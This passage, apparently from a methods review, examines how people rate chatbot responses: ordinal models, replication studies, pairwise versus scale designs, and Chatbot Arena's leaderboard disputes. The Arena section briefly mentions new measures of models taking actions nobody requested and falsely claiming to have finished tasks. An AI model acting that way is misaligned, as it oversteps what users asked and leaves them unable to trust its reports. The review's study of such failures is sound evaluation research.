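Practice has changed little since 2019. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long computer-generated texts, including 40 on dialogue. Only 9% reported statistical metrics for their human evaluation, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. Among the papers that gave the numbers, the medians were 170 samples and three raters. Mei and colleagues gave credit for reporting any information, so these figures don't show whether the statistics were appropriate.

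### Models built for ordered labels

Researchers can also learn more from their existing labels by fitting an *ordinal mixed-effects model*, which treats the labels as ordered categories and accounts for differences among both raters and contexts.

The ordinal part assumes that a rater has a continuous impression of a response's quality and gives a 0, 1 or 2 depending on where that impression falls relative to two *cutpoints*. Suppose the impressions of NRM-loc's responses follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of its labels, 29.5% were 0s, so the first cutpoint is at −0.54, where 29.5% of the curve lies below it. Another 34.5% were 1s, which puts the second cutpoint at 0.36. If the curve moves right by 0.13, the model predicts 25% 0s, 34% 1s and 41% 2s. NRM-hyb's actual shares were 24%, 37% and 39%, so its responses were better by roughly 0.13 standard deviations.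 The data determine the distance between the cutpoints, so the levels need not be equally spaced.

The mixed-effects part allows raters to differ in how strictly they score and how much they prefer one system over the other. It also allows contexts to differ in how high their scores tend to be and how much they favor one system. It therefore doesn't count five labels on one response as five independent pieces of evidence.

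Howcroft and Rieser (2021) tested the ordinal approach in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* They compared it with a linear mixed-effects model, which makes the same allowances for raters and contexts but treats the labels as evenly spaced numbers. They based their simulations on six datasets, mostly with six-point scales, and varied four things:

- 3 or 10 raters per text
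- 50, 100 or 500 texts per system
- low, average or high variation between raters and between texts
- a true difference of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the average distance between cutpoints

In 100 simulated studies for each combination, the ordinal model always had more power than the linear model, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the linear model with 100. In the real datasets, 9 of the 12 differences between systems were smaller than 0.75 times the distance between cutpoints. With 100 texts and three raters, only the ordinal model could detect a difference of 0.75 with 80% power, unless variation was low.

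Halving the number of texts would save a lot of work, but the comparison favored the ordinal model because the simulated ratings came from a model of the same kind. None of the four true differences was zero, so the simulations can't show whether the ordinal model produces more false alarms. The size of the gain on a three-level scale is unknown.

The basic ordinal model also assumes that a better system has its whole curve farther to the right. The retrieval system and NRM-glo don't fit this assumption. The retrieval system had fewer 0s, which puts it 0.15 standard deviations ahead at the first cutpoint, but also fewer 2s, which puts it 0.12 behind at the second. The model would estimate almost no difference between them, even though they fail in different ways.

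Few researchers use these ordinal models. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on how people use computers and found 10 analyses that used them, compared with 527 identifiable significance tests of other kinds. Of those tests, 319 assumed evenly spaced levels, including some rank tests that researchers often consider safe for ordinal data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts one score from the other before ranking, so it assumes that going from 0 to 1 is as large an improvement as going from 1 to 2. The Friedman test doesn't subtract scores, so spacing was not the problem with the test in the 2015 study.

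### Can averages from different papers be compared?

A standard error accounts for variation across new contexts and raters of the same kind, but not for the effect of using other kinds of context, another rubric or a different way of collecting responses. The 2020 PLATO-2 paper shows how much such changes can matter. Bao and colleagues tested the same systems in two ways with the same scale. In one test, each chatbot talked to itself. In the other, it gave a single response to a fixed context from one of three collections of 60.

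| Coherence | DialoGPT | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to itself | 0.720 | 1.856 |
| Samples from the paper on Google's Meena chatbot | 1.233 | 1.800 |
| Everyday conversations | 1.117 | 1.767 |
| Reddit discussions | 1.283 | 1.767 |

DialoGPT scored at least 0.4 points higher on the fixed contexts, while Blender scored slightly lower. Sampling error probably doesn't explain DialoGPT's jump, even with only 50 conversations in the first test. Bao and colleagues say that DialoGPT tends to repeat itself in longer conversations, and a response that merely repeats the context scores 0 under their rubric. With fixed contexts, DialoGPT never has to continue a conversation that already contains its own repetition.

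Blender's and DialoGPT's scores moved in opposite directions between the two kinds of test, and Blender's lead shrank from 1.14 points to between 0.48 and 0.65. Readers therefore can't correct for the type of test by adding the same amount to every score. If a new chatbot scores 1.2 on fixed contexts and an older one has a published score of 0.720 from self-chats, that doesn't show that the new one is better. To compare them, researchers would have to collect new responses from the old system in the same setting and have the same raters score both.

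The two tests also provide different numbers of independent observations. Each system's 250 self-chat responses come from only 50 conversations, and a chatbot that starts repeating itself may get several 0s in a row. The standard error should be based on the 50 conversations, just as the 2015 study's should be based on its 110 posts.

### What happens when researchers repeat a human evaluation?

The most direct test of a result is to collect the ratings again. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) say a basic requirement of an evaluation is that it support the same conclusions when repeated, but that language researchers almost never check this. Checking is often impractical. For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), many of the same researchers searched for earlier evaluations suitable for repeating.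 Only 13% of papers met the conditions, which included sufficiently low barriers to repeating the study.

Their project, ReproHum, has partner laboratories repeat published evaluations with help from the original researchers. The labs first tried to copy every detail, but later gave this up as unachievable, reasoning that a sound evaluation should produce similar results despite minor differences. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats of six experiments. The table covers six repeats of five of those experiments.

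| What people judged | Systems | Pairs of systems in the same order | Variation in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 3 | 3 of 3 | 26 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 3 | 1 of 3 | 59 |
| Informativeness of summaries | 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 | 30 |
| Overall quality of summaries, repeated twice | 2 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 | 34 |

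The last column is the average spread of each system's scores across the original and its repeats, as a percentage of the mean, corrected for the small number of runs. The organizers consider values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor.

In total, 17 of 29 pairs (59%) kept their order in the repeat, while guessing would get about half right. More than half of the pairs come from the sentence-rewriting experiment, so the total is a rough guide at best. In that experiment, the system with the highest original score, 90 out of 100, came last in the repeat with 46. In the experiment on definitions, the system with the fewest errors originally had the most in the repeat, counting only definitions in which both raters found an error. When definitions in which only one rater found an error were also counted, the original differences disappeared and all three systems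 tied at 78% in the repeat.

In the readability experiment, by contrast, the three systems stayed in the same order when the study was repeated, although their averages all fell by between 0.57 and 0.94 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Comparing the systems within either study would have given the right order, but a reader who compared one system's original score with another's repeated score could easily have picked the wrong winner.

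None of these experiments scored chatbot responses 0, 1 or 2, so the percentages don't carry over directly, but the sample sizes are similar to those in studies that did. The two conflicting repeats in the last row are of an experiment with two raters and about 30 items, where a few changed judgments could reverse the order. Another ReproHum repeat, *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), collected extra ratings of fluency from a broader group of people, from the same people at different times, and with a new definition of fluency. It concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings for truly meaningful comparisons and that its task may have been ambiguous.

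Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that a repeated study can give a different result because it happened to sample different items or raters, or because of poor experimental practice. Chatbot researchers can separate some of these causes by repeating a study in two stages. First, new raters score the old responses, which shows how far the result depended on the original raters. Then the same new raters score responses to new contexts. If the system that scored higher in the original study still leads in the first stage but not in the second, its lead probably depended on the original contexts or on a lucky set of responses.

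## Do other ways of asking people give better answers?

Raters using the 0, 1, 2 scale judge one response at a time, follow written rules and choose from only three scores. Researchers have tried changing each of these conditions.

| Method | What the rater does | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Three-level scale | Scores one response 0, 1 or 2 | Average points per response |
| Continuous scale | Places a response on a long scale, sometimes relative to an example | Average position on that scale |
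| Best–worst ranking | Puts several responses to one context in order | How a system places against these particular rivals |
| Yes/no questions | Says whether a response has a certain property | Share of responses that have it |
| Pairwise comparison | Chooses the better of two responses or conversations | Share of choices won against one rival |
| Live conversation | Talks to the chatbot, then rates it | Average opinion of the people who talked to it |
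| Behavior counts | Marks each response that, say, contradicts the user | How often the behavior occurs |

### Finer scales and rankings

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) tested four ways of asking, with 40 crowd workers each. The workers judged the readability and coherence of three chatbots' responses to 50 Reddit conversations. One group scored each response from 1 to 6. Another saw a human-written response with a value of 100 and scored the chatbots' responses relative to it, from 0 to 999. A third group did the same, except that a formula set the value of the human response. The last group ranked the responses from best to worst.

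| Design | Consistency, coherence | Consistency, readability | Correlation between the two qualities | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 33 min |
| Relative to a fixed 100 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 43 min |
| Relative to a calculated value | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 43 min |
| Ranking | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 33 min |

The researchers concluded that continuous scales give more consistent ratings. The design with a fixed reference gave the most consistent ratings on both qualities, but the other continuous design was slightly less consistent than the 1-to-6 scale on coherence. Both continuous designs also gave workers an example with a stated value, so it's unclear from this study whether the finer scale or the example helped.

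The consistency figures appear to describe the average of all 40 workers, because the whole group scored higher than either its faster or its slower members did separately. Few studies can afford 40 raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 0.83 with 40 raters corresponds to 0.38 with five, and 0.92 corresponds to 0.59. A reference response could therefore help a small study considerably, though it takes about 30% more time.

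Giving raters a reference value may also make it harder for them to judge qualities separately. Workers on the 1-to-6 scale gave readability and coherence nearly unrelated scores, while those with a reference gave the two much the same score. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the reference value anchored both judgments. Researchers who want separate scores for relevance and informativeness should check for this before switching to a continuous scale.

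### Two yes/no questions

The measure most similar to the 0, 1, 2 scale is Google's *sensibleness and specificity average* (SSA), which *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) introduced along with a chatbot called Meena. Raters first say whether a response makes sense in context. If it does, they say whether it is specific to that context. A response that doesn't make sense counts as not specific. SSA is the average of the percentage of responses rated sensible and the percentage rated specific.

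The paper shows why the second question is needed with the example of "GenericBot", which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Such replies often make sense. If 70% of them did and none were specific, GenericBot would score 70% on sensibleness but only 35% on SSA.

Now suppose that a response scores 0 if it doesn't make sense, 1 if it makes sense but is generic, and 2 if it is also specific. Sensibleness is then the share of 1s and 2s, and specificity is the share of 2s, so

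SSA = ((p₁ + p₂) + p₂) / 2 = mean / 2.

The full version of Meena reached an SSA of 79%, against 86% for people. On a 0, 1, 2 scale with these definitions, the means would be 1.58 and 1.72. SSA therefore depends on the same assumption of equal steps as the mean. Its advantage is that researchers normally publish the two percentages it averages, which the two-share check requires.

Specificity is not quite the same as informativeness, though, because a response that repeats a detail from the message is specific to it but adds nothing. Raters also still disagreed on the simpler questions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity, and the pilot surveys by Lowe and colleagues showed the same gap.

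SSA scores from different studies are as hard to compare as mean ratings. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) applied the measure to a chatbot that plays a fixed role. Because the role and the language of the questions differed from Meena's, the researchers transcribed 100 calls between people and had crowd workers label those also, rather than rely on the published human score.

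### Choosing between two responses

*An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (Lee, Lim and Sedoc, 2020) compared ten systems by showing crowd workers a context and two responses and asking them to choose the better one or declare a tie. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between workers, was only between 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers could still rank systems with statistical significance because random disagreements largely cancel out over hundreds of choices.

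The whole project cost about $1,300, at one cent per choice. Pairwise comparison gets expensive as systems are added. Comparing ten systems means comparing 45 pairs, which takes 27,000 choices with 200 contexts and three workers per pair, and costs $270. Having three workers rate every response instead would take 6,000 ratings, or $60 if each rating also cost one cent.

Researchers often turn the choices into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each system a strength, s:

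chance that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A beats B two thirds of the time, A is twice as strong as B. If B is also twice as strong as C, the model predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time.

The ranking still depends on how researchers summarize the choices. On one set of 200 contexts, Facebook's Blender chatbot beat more opponents than any other system, and even beat two sets of human replies. The Bradley–Terry model ranked it fifth, because that model uses how often a system wins each match-up, while a count of beaten opponents treats narrow and large wins the same. Blender also lost narrowly to a much weaker system. Lee and colleagues read the choices from that match-up and found 54 in which the worker had picked the clearly worse response, all made by the same seven workers.

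A pairwise result also doesn't show how good either system is, so a reader who sees only the win rate can mistake the better of two bad systems for a good one. Suppose system B's responses all score 0, and system A's do too, except for 10% that score 1. A wins 10% of the comparisons and ties the rest. A would have the same record if B's responses all scored 1 and A's did too, except for 10% that scored 2. Both systems are nearly useless in the first case, with means of 0.10 for A and 0 for B, but usable in the second, with means of 1.10 and 1.00.

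Ratings keep this information. If two systems answered the same contexts, researchers can also work out wins, losses and ties from the ratings, as Shang and colleagues did in 2015, but they can't recover ratings from wins and losses. In this conversion, two responses with the same label count as tied, even when every rater would prefer one of them.

### What a forced choice hides

In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues compared a forced choice with a more flexible question. Crowd workers chatted with pairs of chatbots built on GPT-2. At each turn, some workers had to pick the better of two responses, while others could select one, both or neither, depending on which they found appropriate.

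In one match-up, the first chatbot won the forced choice 62% to 38%. With the flexible question, workers approved of 58% of the first chatbot's responses and 48% of the second's. They approved of both responses in 10% of turns and neither in 5%. The forced choice showed a lead of 24 points instead of 10 and hid the turns in which workers approved of neither response.

The researchers calculated that the forced choice needed 196 turns and the flexible question 667, and concluded that the forced choice was much more sensitive. But these numbers have different targets. The first is the number of turns needed to tell a 60% win rate from an even split, and a 60% win rate means a gap of 20 percentage points between the chatbots:

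7.85 × 0.25 / 0.10² = 196.

A forced choice would need about 785 turns to detect a 10-point gap, or 55% to 45%. It reduces the number of turns needed only to the extent that it widens the gap, as it did in this match-up.

The study also tried showing one response at a time and asking whether it was appropriate. Workers approved of 83% to 94% of responses, and the smallest chatbot came first, although it had done worse than a larger version in the other tests. Liu and colleagues suspect that some workers approved of everything, which is hard to detect when there is only one option. Each chatbot had just 11 to 13 conversations in this test, so the ranking is unreliable. Workers comparing pairs favored the response they saw first, selecting it 55% of the time and the other 49%.

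### Which method separates two chatbots best?

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) is the widest comparison of methods. It tested the chatbot Blender against three related chatbots. One lacked Blender's minimum response length, another was a much smaller model, and the third had not been *fine-tuned* (given extra training) on conversations.

In four of the five methods, crowd workers compared two chatbots or rated one, either at every turn or for the whole conversation. When rating one chatbot, they marked whether each response had certain qualities, then scored the conversation from 1 to 5. The fifth method was to compare conversations that each chatbot had held with itself. The table shows how often Blender won on three questions: which chatbot people preferred, which sounded more human and which was more interesting.

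| Rival's difference from Blender | Compared each turn | Compared whole conversations | Rated each turn | Rated at the end | Compared self-chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter responses | 74–84% | 77–85% | 52–60% | 58–65% | 73–83% |
| Smaller model | 49–55% | 56–61% | 52–59% | 60–66% | 55–57% |
| No fine-tuning | 85–93% | 54–70% | 60–64% | 70–73% | 61–66% |

No method was the most sensitive in every test. Comparing whole conversations was most sensitive to the difference in length, ratings at the end of a conversation were most sensitive to model size, and turn-by-turn comparison was most sensitive to fine-tuning. The chatbot without fine-tuning often gave replies that made little sense in context. The researchers think people notice this more easily when they are in the middle of a conversation with a better reply on screen than when they read a transcript later.

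The result for length is weaker evidence for pairwise comparison than it looks, because workers can easily see that one chatbot writes more when the responses are side by side. If workers simply like longer responses, the method is sensitive to a preference that researchers may not want to reward.

The percentages also make some methods look better than they are. For the turn-by-turn methods, Smith and colleagues ignored the opening turns and counted each whole conversation as a win for the chatbot that did better in it, because these choices separated the chatbots most. The 93% for preference in the last row would be 80% if every turn counted equally. Smith and colleagues also assumed that Blender was the best chatbot, so a method scored well if its results matched that assumption.

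Rating took much less work than pairwise comparison. Each pairwise method took about six hours of work for one pair and one question, while rating a chatbot on all three questions, both at every turn and at the end, took 4.4 hours. Covering all six pairs of the four chatbots on all three questions would take more than 100 hours with either pairwise method, compared with about 18 hours of rating. However, the ratings shifted from day to day, so the researchers had to collect them for all four chatbots at the same time. The scores given at the end varied most across successive batches of the data and depended more on the last few turns than on the first.

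### Talking first and rating afterwards

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), Ji, Graham and colleagues had crowd workers choose a topic, write at least ten messages to a chatbot and then rate the conversation. The workers used a slider marked from 0 to 100 to show how much they agreed with each of seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting."

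Each worker talked to five ordinary chatbots and one deliberately bad one, in random order. The bad chatbot replied with random lines from other conversations, with some words swapped for words from elsewhere. If a worker didn't rate it significantly lower than the others, the researchers discarded that worker's data. Workers didn't have to agree with one another to pass this check. It removed 30% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second.

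The researchers then corrected for strictness:

standardized score = (rating − worker's average rating) / standard deviation of the worker's ratings.

Suppose a harsh worker averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20, and a generous one averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10. A 60 from the first and an 80 from the second both become +1.

When Ji and colleagues repeated the study, the overall scores of the ten chatbots correlated at 0.969 with those from the first run. The correlation for how robotic the chatbots seemed was lower, at 0.646. The overall correlation is high partly because the best and worst chatbots were far apart, and it can stay high even when results for closely matched chatbots change. The two runs led to the same conclusion about statistical significance for 82% of pairs of chatbots.

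This evidence of repeatability is much stronger than any for the 0, 1, 2 scale, but it comes from the whole procedure, not just the slider. Researchers could also add a bad chatbot to a three-level study and, if each rater scored enough responses, standardize the scores. Standardizing removes information about how good the chatbots are overall, because every rater's average becomes zero, so the original ratings are worth publishing too.

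The work was also slow, at almost seven minutes per conversation. The first run's 1,525 conversations took about 170 hours, or 17 hours per chatbot.

### Counting specific behaviors

A developer can't tell from a low score what to fix. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, proposed having raters mark specific behaviors in every response, such as ignoring the user, contradicting something the chatbot said earlier, or getting a fact wrong. This gives a rate for each behavior. The four chatbots they tested ignored the user in about 10% of responses and went against common sense in about 15% to 20%.

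They tested this against three other methods on the same 400 conversations between students and the chatbots. Trained annotators who had not taken part in the conversations rated each response from 1 to 5, rated each whole conversation from 1 to 5, or chose the better of two conversations. The table shows how many of the six pairs of chatbots each method separated at the 5% significance level, with about the same number of conversations per method.

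| Quality | Each response rated | Whole conversation rated | Two conversations compared | Behaviors counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3 | 2 | 0 | Ignoring the user: 2; irrelevant remark: 2 |
| Informativeness | 4 | 2 | 1 | Correct fact: 5; wrong fact: 6 |
| Consistency | 2 | 2 | 1 | Contradicting itself: 5; contradicting the user: 1; repetition: 3 |

Rating each response for relevance did at least as well as counting irrelevant ones. For informativeness, counting facts worked better than rating, perhaps because it tallies correct and wrong facts separately instead of combining them into one score.

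Annotators also agreed more about most behaviors than about ratings or comparisons. Training may explain some of this. Before counting a behavior, annotators had to label three practice conversations, see their mistakes and pass a test. The paper describes no such training for the other methods.

To see which measures mattered to users, the researchers checked how well each one predicted the students' own ratings of their conversations. Relevance, consistency and emotional understanding predicted those ratings fairly well, and behavior counts were generally better predictors than ratings or comparisons of the same quality. Informativeness predicted them poorly under every method. At least for casual chat, this casts some doubt on a rubric that withholds the second point from any response without new information. The students had no particular question to answer, and someone who asks a chatbot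 for facts would surely care more about getting them.

Counting all the behaviors that Finch and colleagues recommended took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation. Rating every response on eight qualities took 19.9 minutes, comparing two conversations took 4.4, and rating a conversation as a whole took 2.8. The researchers still considered rating whole conversations probably the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality.

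Comparison worked poorly here but well in some of the tests by Smith and colleagues, probably because the task was different. Annotators had to compare two conversations of about 30 turns each, on whatever subjects the students had brought up, which is much harder than comparing two replies to the same message.

### Public votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known human evaluation of current models. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and it compares answers in pairs, without a rubric. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the more helpful one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and a model with an 11-point lead wins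 about 52%.

Voters bring their own questions, so the prompts are more varied than any researcher's list. But the voters are whoever visits the site, and a vote doesn't show whether an answer won because it was relevant, informative, long or nicely formatted. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that developers can fit a model to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) made the more serious criticism that some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. Even if all the versions were equally good, one would score highest by chance. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Meta had tested at least 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

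Arena replied that its rules, published in March 2024, let any company test several versions. It said the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that a company would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that new votes would gradually erase that gain. Arena promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

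The two estimates differ so widely mainly because they are based on different standard deviations. The best of ten random scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. The best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5. One score in the dispute had a margin of error of 27 points, or a standard error of about 14. With that much noise, the best of ten identical models would score about 21 points above their average through luck alone.

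Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of tuning a model to please voters. According to The Decoder, Meta admitted that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimized for the site, and the ordinary version did much worse.

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major lab used Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Its customers include companies whose models it ranks, which is a reason to want its methods and data open to outside checks.

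Arena has also started to measure more than preferences. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes new measures of whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. These measures are much closer to counts of behavior than to votes. Votes can miss such failures because a user who chooses the more helpful answer may never discover that the model falsely claimed to have finished the task.

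### Recent studies with smaller groups of raters

Researchers still run their own pairwise studies. *HEART* (2026) compared 16 language models with people at giving emotional support. Fifteen raters judged each pair of responses on a five-point preference scale and explained their choices. The researchers deliberately kept their rubric from the raters, so the results reflect what people found supportive rather than how well they applied a definition. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.673.

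Agreement was lower in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), where two raters judged which of two conversations would satisfy a user more. They answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings. When neither rater chose that answer, they agreed 65% of the time, with a kappa of 0.304. The best system in the 2015 Weibo study had a similar kappa, so choosing between two good conversations can apparently be as subjective as scoring one.

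Pairwise choices at each turn can also show whether people's preferences shift as a conversation gets longer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) used this method to compare a model's responses with human ones.

Cao and Huang asked people to score conversations from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction. They measured each quality with several narrower questions and combined the scores. Narrower questions can make a vague quality easier to judge, but researchers must then decide how much weight to give each one.

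These recent studies show what researchers do with current models, but each used only one way of asking people, so they can't show which way works best. The studies that compared methods directly date from 2019 to 2023 and used chatbots that often contradicted themselves or lost track of the conversation. Their findings about cost, order effects and the lack of absolute quality levels probably still hold. Their findings about sensitivity may not, because today's models make fewer obvious mistakes. More responses will reach the top of a three-level scale, which favors asking people to compare responses, but more of those comparisons will be between two good answers that differ mainly in style.

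Researchers can combine the methods by showing a rater two responses to the same context in random order, asking for a 0, 1 or 2 for each, and then asking which is better. Suppose both responses get a 2 in 85 of 100 contexts, and raters prefer system A's response in 55 of those and system B's in 30. The scores show that both systems are usually good, and the choices show that people like A more. But each response's score may depend on the one beside it, as crowd workers' ratings of the human and GPT-2 stories did, so averages from such a study aren't comparable with averages from raters who saw one response at a time.
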